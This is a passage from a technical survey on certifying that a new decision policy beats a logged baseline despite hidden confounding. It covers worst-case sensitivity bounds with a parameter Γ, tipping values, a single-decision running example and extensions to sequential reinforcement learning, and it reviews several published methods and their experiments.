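The baseline's 0.52 needs no such treatment because it is the average outcome of the logged decisions. Subtracting it gives the guaranteed gain:

| Γ | Lowest value of "always B" | Guaranteed gain | 95% lower bound on that gain |
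|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.080 | 0.064 |
| 1.1 | 0.568 | 0.048 | 0.031 |
| 1.25 | 0.520 | 0 | −0.019 |
| 2 | 0.360 | −0.160 | −0.170 |

The last column uses the same normal approximation as the original certificate. The tipping value is 1.25 ignoring sampling error and about 1.19 allowing for it. For the restricted candidate in the log where a rule barred B from some contexts, the corresponding values are 1.25 and about 1.18, the latter being lower because there are fewer records.

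A tipping value is easier to judge when the team translates it into staff behavior. At Γ = 1.25, a hidden factor would remove the gain if it led staff to choose B in 23% of the cases where it would succeed and 17% of the cases where it would fail. Experienced staff could easily select cases that well without writing down their reasons. If B had succeeded in 80% of its cases, the tipping value would have been 2.5, and removing the gain would have required staff to choose B in 29% of the cases where it would succeed and 9% of the cases where it would fail.

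### What is lost without the averaging constraint

If the analyst ignores the constraint and minimizes the plain weighted sum, the bound falls to 0.12 + 0.48/Γ for small values of Γ, and the tipping value drops from 1.25 to 1.20. At Γ = 1.20, the 1,200 successes account for 5,200 cases, so the 800 failures would need a weight of 6 to account for the rest. That exceeds the limit of 5.8, so no hidden factor could produce this bound.

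Without the constraint, the bound also depends on how the team scores the outcomes. If success is scored as 0 and failure as −1, the unconstrained calculation at Γ = 2 gives −0.72, which is 0.28 on the original scale. The original scoring gave 0.36. The two scorings produce the two terms inside the max( ) above, so the sharp bound is always the larger of the two.

Dividing by the sum of the weights avoids the dependence on scoring but still gives a looser bound than the constraint does. At Γ = 2, successes get a weight of 3 and failures a weight of 9, so the weights total 10,800 and the bound is 3,600 / 10,800 = 0.333. Rescaling the weights to the correct total would reduce the 3 to 2.78, which the model does not allow. The tipping value under this method is about 1.23.

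With several recorded contexts, the constraint has to hold in each one. Suppose B always succeeded in half of the contexts and always failed in the other half, with a propensity of 0.2 throughout. Under the model, "always B" is then worth 0.50 at any finite Γ, because B's outcomes do not vary within any context, so a hidden factor cannot change the estimate. An analyst who only makes the weights average correctly over the whole log would get 0.30 at Γ = 2, by moving weight from the successful contexts to the unsuccessful ones. That shift contradicts the context frequencies recorded in the log.

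### Searching for a policy with a guaranteed gain

Kallus and Zhou turned the model into a search method in 2018. They minimize worst-case regret, which in their usage is the candidate's expected loss minus the baseline's. With higher outcomes counted as better, this is the same as maximizing the worst-case gain. Let c(a|x) be the candidate's probability of action a and d(a|x) the baseline's. As Kallus and Zhou revised it in 2019, the method works as follows:

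1. Give each logged record the score (c(a|x) − d(a|x)) × outcome, using the action a that it contains.
2. Sort the records of each action by score. The worst-case weights are the highest allowed below some cut-off and the lowest allowed above it, so the computer only has to search for the cut-off.
3. Divide by the sum of the weights for each action, and add up the results to get the worst-case gain.
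4. Adjust the policy to raise the gain under those weights, then return to step 1.

The original version sorted all the records together, used one cut-off, and divided by a single sum of weights. In both versions, the search includes the baseline, whose gain over itself is zero, so the best worst-case gain is never negative.

For the original version, Kallus and Zhou proved that with probability at least 1 − α, the true gain is at least the worst-case estimate minus an allowance for the flexibility of the set of policies and a further term:

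> (C/ν) × √( 8 × ln(5/α) / n )

Here C is an upper limit on the size of an outcome and is at least 1, ν is the smallest true propensity, and n is the number of records. In the running example at Γ = 1.1, ν could be as low as 1 / 5.4, and this term alone is about 0.33. Even if the worst-case estimate were 0.048, the guaranteed gain in the table above, the team would need roughly 470,000 records to certify an improvement this way. Like the methods for missing support, the search is better suited to choosing a candidate, which the team then tests on separate records at several values of Γ.

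Kallus and Zhou also offer a less cautious version that limits the total departure of the weights from their usual values. Setting the limit at half the maximum possible departure raises the bound on "always B" at Γ = 2 from 0.36 to 0.40. This version suits a team that expects hidden reasons to have affected only some decisions, but the team must also assume a size for the limit. It improved on the standard version in one of their simulations and did worse on data from a stroke trial.

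### The hormone-therapy experiment

In the 2019 revision, Kallus and Zhou used the Women's Health Initiative to test whether their method would avoid harm. They learned policies from 48,458 women in the observational study and evaluated them on 13,594 women in the randomized trial. The outcome was systolic blood pressure, where lower is better. They subtracted a fixed bonus from treated women's outcomes to represent relief of menopausal symptoms, and varied its size between 0.5 and 1.5 points. The baseline was to treat no one.

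With a bonus of 0.93, standard importance weighting and a method based on regression forests both learned policies that did worse than treating no one. The robust method did better than the baseline for some values of Γ. This pattern held for bonuses between about 0.7 and 1. With smaller bonuses, treatment was nearly always harmful, and the robust method avoided the harm but offered no gain. With larger bonuses, treatment helped almost everyone, and standard weighting did better because the robust method treated too few women.

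They also checked how each policy would do if the true Γ were larger than the one used to learn it. A policy learned at Γ = 1.05 could be considerably worse than the baseline at a true Γ of 1.1 to 1.2, while one learned at 1.14 stayed safe up to 1.2. Kallus and Zhou considered this range sufficient because leaving out any recorded covariate, apart from strong ones such as age, changed the odds of treatment by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2. But a factor of 0.8 corresponds to Γ = 1.25, so the policy they favored does not quite cover that range.

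The experiment is good evidence that learning from confounded records can produce a harmful policy and that a worst-case search can avoid it. It is weaker evidence for the gains, since the researchers added the treatment's benefit themselves and could see from the trial which values of Γ worked. The two studies also still differ in duration of use.

### A closed form and a more precise estimator

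*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) replaced the search for a cut-off with a formula. In each context, the worst 1/(1 + Γ) of an action's outcomes get the highest allowed weight and the rest get the lowest. At Γ = 2 in the running example, the worst third get a weight of 9 and the other two thirds get a weight of 3. The weights then average exactly 5, so the constraint holds in every context without rescaling.

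To use the formula, the analyst has to estimate the propensities, the cut-off in each context and the average outcomes on either side of it. If the analyst simply inserted these estimates into the formula, their errors would bias the bound. Hess and colleagues add a correction based on the difference between each record's outcome and its prediction, which cancels the largest part of that bias. In large samples, the resulting estimator has the lowest variance possible without further assumptions. Hess and colleagues recommend fitting the estimates on one part of the data and computing the bound on another.

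The theory requires outcomes that vary continuously around the cut-off, so it does not cover two-valued outcomes such as success or failure. In the running example at Γ = 1.25, the printed formula would count the successes at the cut-off twice and give a lower bound of about 1.22 on a success rate, which cannot exceed 1. For two-valued outcomes, a team should use the version with max( ) given earlier.

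Their main simulation had two actions and a hidden factor that pushed every case to one of the limits set by the true Γ. Each method learned a policy, and the table shows the policy's regret relative to choosing actions at random, averaged over ten runs (lower is better). Both robust methods used the correct Γ.

| True Γ | Standard weighting | Worst-case search of 2018 | Closed-form bound |
|---|---|---|---|
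| 2 | −1.31 | −1.21 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.60 | −0.70 | −1.00 |
| 8 | −0.07 | −0.22 | −0.66 |
| 16 | −0.03 | −0.08 | −0.30 |

At Γ = 2, standard weighting performed best, so protecting against moderate confounding hurt performance more than it helped. At Γ = 8, the closed-form method was clearly ahead. All the methods beat random choice on average, but that is much easier than beating an existing service.

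When the true Γ was 7 and the analyst used values up to 100, the closed-form method still did well, while the 2018 search returned to the random baseline. Hess and colleagues count this as a weakness of the older method. A team seeking a certificate might count it as a strength, since returning to the baseline is the correct response when almost any confounding is possible.

Some of the older method's poor results must come from how it estimates outcomes or searches for a policy, rather than from caution about confounding. On a partly simulated dataset, it scored −0.02 at Γ = 1, where it makes no allowance for confounding. The closed-form method and an ordinary doubly robust method did better, scoring −2.42 and −2.19 respectively.

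Hess and colleagues also used the International Stroke Trial, in which patients received aspirin, heparin, both or neither. To create hidden confounding, they deleted 60% of the untreated patients with above-average diastolic blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average pressure, then removed blood pressure from the training data. The outcome was time until death. Their method produced the best policy overall. It performed best at Γ = 24 and poorly at very small values of Γ.

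The best value of Γ, 24, is far larger than the confounding the researchers introduced would imply. If the four groups were the same size and half the patients had above-average blood pressure, the deletions would correspond to a Γ of about 1.9. The Γ that produces the best policy can therefore be a poor guide to the strength of the confounding. A team with only a log could not have found the value 24, because the researchers needed the original randomized trial to compare the policies.

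### Bounding the gain directly or each policy separately

To certify improvement, we can bound the difference in value between the candidate and baseline policies in two ways. A joint bound compares both policies under the same hidden factor and takes the smallest difference across all possible factors. A separate bound subtracts the baseline's highest possible value from the candidate's lowest. The separate bound is also valid, but its two values can come from hidden factors that contradict each other.

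The formulas show the problem. Let low(a,x) and high(a,x) be the limits on the average outcome of action a in context x. Before averaging over contexts, the separate bound is

> Σₐ [ c(a|x) × low(a,x) − d(a|x) × high(a,x) ]

Where the two policies agree, c equals d and the separate bound becomes −Σₐ c(a|x) × ( high(a,x) − low(a,x) ), which is negative whenever the limits differ. The joint bound multiplies each action's outcome by c(a|x) − d(a|x), so contexts where the policies agree contribute zero. The regret bound in Hess and colleagues is separate, and the one in Kallus and Zhou is joint.

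To see the size of the difference, suppose the baseline were "always A". At Γ = 2 the value of this policy is between 0.45 and 0.55, so a separate bound allows it to be 0.10 worse than itself. Now suppose a candidate switches to B in a tenth of the contexts, with the same success rates as in the original log. At Γ = 1.1:

> joint: 0.1 × (0.568 − 0.509) = 0.006
>
> separate: (0.1 × 0.568 + 0.9 × 0.491) − 0.509 = −0.010

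The joint bound certifies the improvement before accounting for sampling error, but the separate bound doesn't. The choice of bound matters more when a candidate policy changes fewer decisions, and cautious teams tend to propose small changes.

When the baseline is the staff who made the logged decisions, only the candidate policy's value needs a bound. Contexts in which the candidate leaves the decision to staff add no uncertainty.

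Hess and colleagues describe maximizing the worst-case gain as equivalent to maximizing the worst-case value. This is true if the baseline's value is known, but in general it is false, because the hidden factor that is worst for the candidate may also lower the baseline's value. Their own appendix points out that different hidden factors can be worst for the two quantities. Suppose again that the baseline is "always A", and take Γ = 1.3:

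| Policy | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.477 | 0.523 |
| Always B | 0.504 | 0.674 |

Maximizing worst-case value selects B, although B could be 0.019 worse than A, whereas maximizing worst-case gain keeps A. The two criteria lead to different choices for every Γ between 1.25 and about 1.40. A team that learns a policy by maximizing worst-case value therefore still needs to check it separately against the baseline before certifying it.

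Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, treat worst-case value and worst-case improvement as separate aims. For two actions, they derive sharp formulas for both and estimate them with a correction for errors in the fitted models. The improvement formula suits a certificate better because it avoids both the contradiction in separate bounds and the loose rescaling in Kallus and Zhou's 2018 method. They criticize that method because its loose bound makes it too conservative and because it needs more accurate propensity estimates than many machine-learning methods can provide. They also say it is limited to policies that change smoothly with their parameters, although Kallus and Zhou give a slower version for decision trees.

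Their two applications show how much the choice of aim can matter. In data from a job-training program, a method that assumed no hidden confounding would have trained nearly everyone. The robust policies were more selective and favored people with more education but lower previous earnings. In data from Head Start, an American preschool program for poor families, the ordinary method would have enrolled no children, while the robust one would have enrolled those from families with lower incomes and less-educated mothers.

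If no group appears to benefit when confounding is ignored, allowing for the worst confounding can only make enrollment look less beneficial. The Head Start result therefore cannot come from a method that requires guaranteed improvement over enrolling nobody. The robust method must have used a different baseline or maximized worst-case value. Maximizing worst-case value can favor enrolling children whose outcomes without the program are especially uncertain. That may be a sensible reason to enroll them, but it does not certify that they would do better.

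### The objection that worst cases are too cautious

The hidden factor in a worst-case bound is unlikely because it must predict almost perfectly which cases will succeed, and staff must respond to it as strongly as Γ allows. A more realistic factor, such as whether a case is easy or hard, needs a larger Γ to produce the same false gain. Requiring a guaranteed gain can therefore mean rejecting policies that are probably better.

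D'Adamo (2023), in *Orthogonal Policy Learning Under Ambiguity*, compares several rules for choosing a policy when the data give only a range for its effect. One of them, minimax regret, selects the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best alternative. In the table for Γ = 1.3, the largest possible shortfall is 0.019 for choosing B and 0.197 for staying with A, so minimax regret selects B. D'Adamo treats the choice of rule as depending on the decision-maker's attitude to ambiguity. All the rules select the same policy when the effect is identified.

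This is a good argument about what to deploy, but it does not make the certificate true. To certify the candidate is to claim that it is no worse than the baseline, and the data do not support that claim at Γ = 1.3. A team that accepts a possible loss of 0.019 for a much larger possible gain should say so, perhaps by including the loss in the certificate as a slack.

Reporting the tipping value also answers part of the objection, because the team does not have to choose a Γ first. The team computes the bound for a fixed candidate over a range of Γ values and reports where the guaranteed gain reaches zero. Readers who consider that much confounding implausible can accept the improvement, and others can reject it without disputing the calculation. For "always B", the tipping value is 1.19, which would persuade few people who know that staff used their own judgment.

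Someone still has to decide whether confounding as strong as the tipping value is plausible, and the tipping value should not be read as the probability that the candidate is better. If the team computes tipping values for 100 candidates on the same records and reports the largest, it will tend to be too high, for the same reason that the largest of 100 estimated gains tends to be. The policy that a robust search chooses also changes with the Γ used, so the team should fix the candidate before computing its tipping value on new records.

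### Assumptions that remain

A bound at a given Γ is valid only if the true confounding is at most Γ for every type of case. Kallus and Zhou point out that we cannot establish from the log that any finite Γ is large enough. If nothing is known about the hidden factors, the correct Γ is infinite, and "always B" is then guaranteed only the 0.12 from its logged successes.

The true propensities must also be above zero. Suppose staff never give B to customers who have threatened to complain, and the log does not record these threats. B's recorded propensity could still be 0.2 in every context, so checks for missing support would pass. But none of the B records come from those customers, so reweighting the records cannot show how they would respond to B. When the recorded propensities are estimates, an error in them shifts the whole range of allowed weights, and increasing Γ does not reliably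 correct for it.

The confidence levels assume independent records. If the 10,000 decisions came from 2,000 customers with five identical records each, the standard errors would be √5 times as large, and the tipping value after sampling error would fall from 1.19 to about 1.13. The model also assumes that one customer's action does not affect another's outcome. This assumption fails if giving everyone B would create a queue for it.

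Finally, the bound applies only to the population and action effects at the time of logging. At Γ = 1.1, the guaranteed gain from "always B" is 0.048. If B's success rate fell by five percentage points after deployment and A's stayed the same, the value of "always B" could drop by about 0.05 and the baseline's by only 0.01, leaving a guaranteed gain of less than 0.01 even before sampling error.

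## Worst-case bounds for sequences of decisions

A hidden factor that barely affects any single decision can still invalidate a certificate when each customer or patient goes through several decisions. The importance weight for a sequence is a product with one term per decision, so small errors in the propensities multiply.

### How small errors multiply

*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a service that has two actions, 0 and 1, and no recorded context. Each sequence begins with a fair coin toss that is not logged. At every step, the behavior policy chooses action 1 with probability √Γ / (1 + √Γ) if the coin landed heads and 1 / (1 + √Γ) if it landed tails. The outcome is 1 for heads and 0 for tails regardless of the actions, so every policy has an expected outcome of 0.5.

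At Γ = 2 the two probabilities are 0.586 and 0.414. A single choice of action 1 is √2 times as likely after heads as after tails, and ten in a row are 2⁵ = 32 times as likely. So 32 of every 33 logged sequences that contain only action 1 follow heads. With unlimited data, importance weighting estimates the value of "always 1" as 32/33 and of "always 0" as 1/33. The table shows the estimate for "always 1" at other settings.

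| Γ | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 1.25 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.999 |

These estimates use propensities that depend on all the actions so far. With Γ = 2 and ten steps, an analyst who instead used the overall rate of 0.5 at every step would get an impossible success rate of 2.4 for "always 1". The analyst could detect this mistake with the usual check that the weights average 1, because they would average 2.5. The weights from the history-based propensities do average 1, so they pass the check.

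Worst-case bounds deteriorate in the same way. Suppose the service in the running example makes several decisions per customer, followed by a single success or failure. Staff choose B with probability 0.2 at each decision, regardless of the recorded history. Of the customers who receive B every time, 60% succeed, compared with 52% of all customers. The example ignores sampling error, even though such sequences are rare in the log.

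We can find the lowest value of "always B" by applying the single-decision bound once for each decision. At Γ = 1.1, the first application lowers 0.60 to 0.568, the second lowers that to 0.533, and so on.

| Decisions per customer | Lowest value of "always B" at Γ = 1.1 | Tipping value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.568 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0.427 | 1.046 |
| 10 | 0.292 | 1.023 |

With five decisions, the apparent gain could be false if staff chose B about 20.6% of the time for customers who would succeed under "always B" and 19.3% of the time for the others. Few teams could rule out such a small difference. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) likewise warns that setting separate limits for each step may give bounds too conservative to be useful.

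### How long the hidden factor lasts

The tipping values are small because the same hidden factor, whether the customer would succeed, influences all the decisions. Suppose instead that every decision has its own success or failure, and that each new case is easy or hard regardless of the customer's earlier ones. The single-decision bound then applies to each decision separately, so the tipping value stays at 1.25 however many decisions there are. At Γ = 1.1, for example, "always B" produces at least 5 × 0.568 = 2.84 successes over five decisions, compared with 2.60 for the baseline.

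Whether unrecorded factors persist from one decision to the next depends on the application. In *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, Bruns-Smith (2022) expects unrecorded medical factors almost always to persist, since a patient's socio-economic status rarely changes between hospital visits. Oil supply shocks that influence a central bank's decisions may be close to independent from one quarter to the next.

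*Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (Kausik, Lu and colleagues, 2022) shows how this difference limits what we can learn from a log. Each sequence has H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, so the largest possible error is H.

| Hidden factor | With a limit on Γ slightly above 1 | With no limit on Γ |
|---|---|---|
| New at each step | Error of order εH is unavoidable, and known methods keep it within order εH² | Error can be of order H |
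| Lasts between steps | Standard methods can have an error of order H | Error can be of order H, except in special cases |

Here ε measures how far Γ exceeds 1. Some error is unavoidable because two services can produce identical logs even though the candidate's values differ by 2εH. With ε = 0.05 and H = 10 steps, the difference is 1 out of a possible 10. The upper limit on the error grows with H² because a small error in predicting the next state can occur at every step and affect all the remaining rewards.

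A log cannot establish whether hidden confounding exists, but it can contain signs that a hidden factor lasts. If the factor is new at each step, earlier events should not help predict what happens next, given the current recorded state and action. If customers were lastingly easy or hard, in the proportions used earlier, 60% would succeed after a previous success and 44% after a previous failure. Such a difference means that the recorded state leaves out something that persists. This missing factor may not have influenced staff, so the difference is not evidence of confounding, but it does rule out methods that assume a new factor at each step. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because a lasting factor may affect the recorded events only slightly.

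### When only one decision is confounded

Sometimes an expert makes the first decision using private information and staff then follow a protocol based on recorded measurements. Namkoong and colleagues developed a bound for this situation. The analyst must know which decision is confounded, and the procedure is as follows:

1. Use ordinary importance weights for the decisions before and after the confounded one.
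2. For each action available at the confounded decision, fit a regression that predicts the weighted outcome from the recorded history. Multiply the squared error by Γ whenever the actual outcome is below the prediction, which pulls the predictions down.
3. Use logged outcomes for the cases that received the candidate's action, and the lowered predictions for the cases that did not.

With one decision and the running example's numbers, step 2 finds the prediction f that minimizes 0.60 × (1 − f)² + 0.40 × Γ × f². The solution is

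> f = 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.40 × Γ)

which is 0.43 at Γ = 2. The lowest value of "always B" is then 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.43 = 0.46. This is higher than the 0.36 in the previous section because Namkoong and colleagues use Rosenbaum's Γ instead of Tan's. On their scale, the tipping value of 1.25 becomes 1.5.

They compare this bound with a naive one that divides every positive weighted outcome by Γ and multiplies every negative one by Γ. In the example, the naive bound at Γ = 2 is 0.30, and its tipping value is about 1.15. It is looser because it discounts even the successes in the log and lowers the weight of successes without giving more weight to failures.

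The regression also keeps the computation manageable. In a problem with eight actions and five steps, bounding every sequence of later actions separately would take 8⁵ = 32,768 regressions. Namkoong and colleagues need only eight because they average over the candidate's later actions.

They tested the bound on a simulator of sepsis treatment with up to five steps, in which discharge scores +1 and death −1. Two of the policies they compared differed only in whether to give antibiotics at the first step. At that step, the simulated doctors gave antibiotics more often to patients whose hidden factor favored recovery, with a true Γ of 5. Their later decisions used only recorded information. The lower bound for giving antibiotics met the upper bound for withholding them at Γ = 5.6 under the better method and at 1.75 under the naive one. Only the better method could therefore confirm the correct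 ranking at the true level of confounding, and it did so narrowly.

A second simulation modeled speech therapy for autistic children, with two decisions and confounding only in the second. In one version, with a true Γ of 2, a policy that adapted to each child's progress was worse than a fixed one, but standard evaluation ranked it higher. The lower bound at Γ = 2 showed that confounding could explain the apparent advantage. In another version, the adaptive policy was better, and the method supported that conclusion up to Γ = 4.2.

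In both simulations, only one known decision was confounded, as the method assumes. If doctors also used private information in later decisions, the bound could be too high. Namkoong and colleagues expect that even two to five confounded decisions would require a different approach, because the optimization would no longer be convex and a search could get stuck at a solution that is not the best. They also found that overlap became a problem and estimation became difficult beyond ten steps. The bound still depends on importance weights, so allowing for confounding does not make up for sequences of decisions missing from the data.

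### When the hidden factor is new at each step

Bruns-Smith's method allows confounding at every step but assumes that the hidden factor is independent from one step to the next. The recorded states then form a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Confounding makes the transition probabilities uncertain. If staff chose B mainly when hidden conditions were favorable, B leads to a good state more often in the log than it would if staff always chose it.

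Let b be the propensity of the logged action. The true probability of each next state equals the logged probability times an unknown factor between

> b + (1 − b)/Γ and Γ + b × (1 − Γ)

and the corrected probabilities must add up to 1. The analyst works backward:

1. At the last step, find the corrected probabilities that give the lowest expected reward for each state and action. This is a small linear program.
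2. Average over the candidate's actions to get the lowest value of each state.
3. Move back one step, add those values to the immediate rewards, and repeat.
4. Average over the starting states to get the lower bound for the candidate.

This is a version of fitted-Q evaluation, which estimates the value of each action by predicting its reward plus the value of the next state. Bruns-Smith also offers a sharper version based on robust Markov decision processes, which find a policy's worst value over a set of possible transition probabilities. The sharper version requires the behavior policy's probabilities to add up to 1 across actions for each value of the hidden variable. The fitted-Q version does not enforce this constraint because it treats each action separately.

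The robust version can also include a second sensitivity parameter, Δ, which limits how far the hidden factor could change the odds of reaching each next state. If specialists are confident that the factor affects choices much more than results, a small Δ can make certification possible even when Γ is large. Setting Δ very large avoids that assumption. The analyst also sets how common the hidden factor is, though this made little difference in the experiments.

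Bruns-Smith tested four small simulated problems with 4 to 20 steps. In each, the candidate was better than the behavior policy without confounding. The fitted-Q bound fell to the behavior policy's value at Γ = 6 in one problem and at Γ below 3 in the others. In two problems, the robust version stayed above that value at every setting tested, with Γ and Δ ranging from 1.1 to 10. In a third, a grid task, it did so with Δ = 2.

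He then compared this approach with the bound of Namkoong and colleagues in a setting where only the first decision was confounded, giving each method its own correct sensitivity parameters.

| Problem | Steps | Candidate's value without confounding | Bound of Namkoong and colleagues | Robust bound of Bruns-Smith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy problem | 5 | 0.519 | 0.044 | 0.254 |
| Graph | 4 | 0.701 | 0.028 | 0.399 |
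| Mountain car | 20 | −15.7 | −64.5 | −16.0 |
| Grid | 8 | −0.359 | −2.391 | −0.411 |

Bruns-Smith attributes the large differences to the assumption that hidden factors do not last. The comparison doesn't fully isolate that assumption, because the older bound also uses importance weights, which are unreliable over 20 steps. When he gave both methods the same Γ, the older bound improved for the first two problems but remained unusable for the others. His bound is valid only if the assumption holds, so its tightness doesn't justify choosing it for a service with lasting customer types.

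*Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders* (Bruns-Smith and Zhou, 2023) extends the approach to continuous states, where there are too many possible values to count transitions. Each linear program has the same closed-form solution that Hess and colleagues use for single decisions, with the outcome replaced by the reward plus the worst-case value of the next state. The analyst estimates the cut-off with one regression and the lowest value with another, and applies a similar correction for errors in the cut-off. The method also produces a new policy by choosing the action with the highest worst-case value at each step.

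They applied the method to simulations and to hospital records of sepsis patients. Its main assumption is doubtful for the hospital data because an undiagnosed chronic illness would affect a patient throughout the stay. The bounds show how sensitive a policy is to passing influences on doctors' choices, but they do not cover such an illness.

Kausik and colleagues tightened the bound for services whose transition probabilities stay the same over time. In such a service, one fixed set of transition probabilities produced the whole log, but Bruns-Smith's backward calculation can choose a different worst-case set at each step. The method of Kausik and colleagues searches for a single set that applies to every step. With unlimited data, its bound is at least as high as the fitted-Q bound, and it was higher in their grid experiments. However, the optimization is harder because it is not convex.

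### When the hidden factor lasts

A lasting factor can cause errors even if it never influenced the logged actions. Suppose half of customers have easy problems and half have hard ones. Action A solves no problems, and action B solves all the easy ones but none of the hard ones. Software chooses between A and B at random with equal probability, and customers whose problems aren't solved come back once.

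"Always B" solves 50% of problems, and its second attempt never helps. In the log, however, returning customers include people with easy problems who received A the first time. B therefore solves a third of returning customers' problems. Fitted-Q evaluation applies that rate to customers who have already received B and estimates

> 0.50 + 0.50 × 1/3 = 0.67

The software chose at random, so there is no confounding here and Γ is 1. Kausik and colleagues prove that in such cases fitted-Q evaluation, and any method whose bound is always below the fitted-Q estimate, can have an error of order H. Bruns-Smith notes that importance weighting remains valid if the hidden factor did not affect the actions. In this example, it gives the correct 0.50 because it uses only customers who received B at every attempt. Adding the previous action to the recorded state would correct the fitted-Q estimate here.

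Kausik and colleagues show that the team may be able to recover the hidden factor if it stays the same throughout a sequence. They group sequences by how the recorded states change, estimate the candidate's value within each group, and average the results. The method needs no limit on Γ because it treats the group as a recorded covariate. In a sepsis simulator, it did much better than fitted-Q evaluation that ignored the factor.

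The sequences must be long enough to distinguish the groups. If easy customers succeed 70% of the time and hard ones 30%, counting successes would classify 84% of customers correctly after five decisions and about 97% after 20. This approach would not work for a service with only two or three decisions per customer, or for a factor that changes slowly, such as a worsening illness.

Kallus and Zhou bound the long-run average reward when decisions continue indefinitely. Rather than multiplying weights over the whole sequence, they use one ratio for each recorded state s:

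> w(s) = share of time the candidate spends in s / share of time the behavior policy spends in s

Weighting the logged rewards by the ratios w(s) gives the candidate's value. The analyst finds w(s) from the fact that, in the long run, a policy enters each state as often as it leaves it. That calculation needs the true propensities, which the log gives only within the range Γ allows. The lower bound is the smallest value produced by any ratios and propensities that fit the log.

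Checking one proposed set of ratios is a linear program. Searching over all of them is much harder because the problem multiplies unknown ratios by unknown propensities, which makes it nonconvex. An exact version grows faster than exponentially with the number of states. Even for the nine-state grid in Kallus and Zhou's experiments, one approximation would take on the order of 9⁹, or about 390 million, operations per iteration. They recommend a general-purpose solver for small problems and an approximate gradient search for larger ones.

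If the approximate search stops before reaching the true minimum, the reported lower bound is too high, and the team may certify a candidate that it should reject. The experiments show that the bounds stabilize as the log grows, but this does not rule out the error.

They also require w(s) to be the same for every value of the hidden factor. This often fails when the factor is fixed for each person, although they say the condition covers both that case and a factor that is new at each step. Suppose B leaves 80% of easy customers and 40% of hard ones satisfied, A leaves half of each group satisfied, and the behavior policy chooses equally between them. "Always B" then multiplies time in the satisfied state by 0.80/0.65 = 1.23 for easy customers and by 0.40/0.45 = 0.89 for hard ones. A team with lasting customer types cannot assume the bound applies. Bruns-Smith interprets the condition as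 requiring a new factor at each step.

### Bounds that do not use Γ

Without a defensible value for Γ, a team can still use the possible range of rewards. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, start from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables can influence which others. Their graph allows a hidden factor to affect the action, the reward and the next state, but the factor must be new at each step. The lower bound for taking action a in state s is

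> P(a|s) × [ average logged reward + γ × average lower bound of the next state ]
>
> + (1 − P(a|s)) × [ lowest possible reward + γ × lowest bound of any state ]

where P(a|s) is the action's frequency in the log and γ is the discount factor. The first part uses cases that received the action. The second assumes the worst for all the others. For a single decision between A and B, the bound on "always B" is 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.12, the same as with an infinite Γ.

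This bound can never exceed the behavior policy's value. That value averages the logged results of all the actions, while the bound keeps the results of one action and replaces the rest with the worst possible ones. The same comparison holds at every earlier step. The bound therefore cannot certify an improvement over the behavior policy, however good the candidate is. It could show that a candidate exceeds a fixed safety floor or a different baseline with a much lower value.

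A policy that maximizes the bound may still perform far better than the bound guarantees. Li and colleagues trained neural networks to maximize such a bound on 12 Atari video games. The demonstrator, a game-playing system, saw the full screen, while the learner saw it with some areas hidden. In Pong, for example, the learner could not see the opponent. An ordinary learner can wrongly conclude that shots to the center work well, because the demonstrator tends to play them when the opponent is stuck in a corner.

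After a million training steps, the new method's average score, scaled for differences between games, was 1.04 times the demonstrator's. Three ordinary deep learning methods scored between 0.09 and 0.13. One of them was trained directly in the masked games and usually began to improve only after three million steps, so it might have done better with longer training.

The new policy scored less than the demonstrator in five of the 12 games, which would matter for a certificate but does not show in the average. Its raw scores in those games ranged from 60% of the demonstrator's in Breakout to 84% in Asterix. The experiments also violate the theory's assumption, since an opponent's position carries over from one frame to the next. The neural network only approximates the bound, and the software estimates the worst next state from a sample.

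Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, use the opposite bound to speed up later learning. They assume the best possible results for actions the log does not contain, which gives an upper bound on how valuable each state could be. While the new system practices, they add a bonus for moving toward states with higher bounds:

> adjusted reward = reward + γ × bound(next state) − bound(current state)

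This adjustment, called reward shaping, leaves the best policy unchanged even if the bound is wrong. It can only affect how quickly the system finds that policy.

They tested it in 18 settings based on six simulated robot tasks, hiding one or more sensor readings in each setting. The scores below are relative to soft actor-critic, a standard learning method, trained with the same readings missing.

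| Method | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shaping with the causal upper bound | 1.29 | 1.09 |
| Shaping with an ordinary estimate of state values | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Standard method with memory of past observations | 1.93 | 0.89 |

The method with memory has the highest mean because it did extremely well in a few settings, including two where its score was about nine times the standard method's, but it did badly on several of the harder tasks. Its successes suggest the system could sometimes infer the missing readings from earlier observations, which means those readings were not independent at each step. Causal shaping did worse than the standard method in three of the 18 settings, by 21% in one.

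### Which methods can support a certificate

The Atari and robot experiments measured policies by running them, and most of the reported gains are averages over many tasks. A certificate requires a lower bound on one candidate policy's value that can exceed the baseline's value, under assumptions the team is willing to defend.

| Method | What it assumes about the hidden factor | Can it certify improvement over the behavior policy? |
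|---|---|---|
| Namkoong and colleagues | Affects one known decision | Yes, at a stated Γ and over few steps |
| Bruns-Smith; Bruns-Smith and Zhou | New at each step | Yes, at a stated Γ |
| Kausik and colleagues, worst-case transitions | New at each step | Yes, at a stated Γ |
| Kallus and Zhou | Does not change the ratio w(s) | Only if the search finds the true minimum |
| Li and colleagues | New at each step | No |
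| Juliani and colleagues | New at each step | No, because it gives an upper bound |

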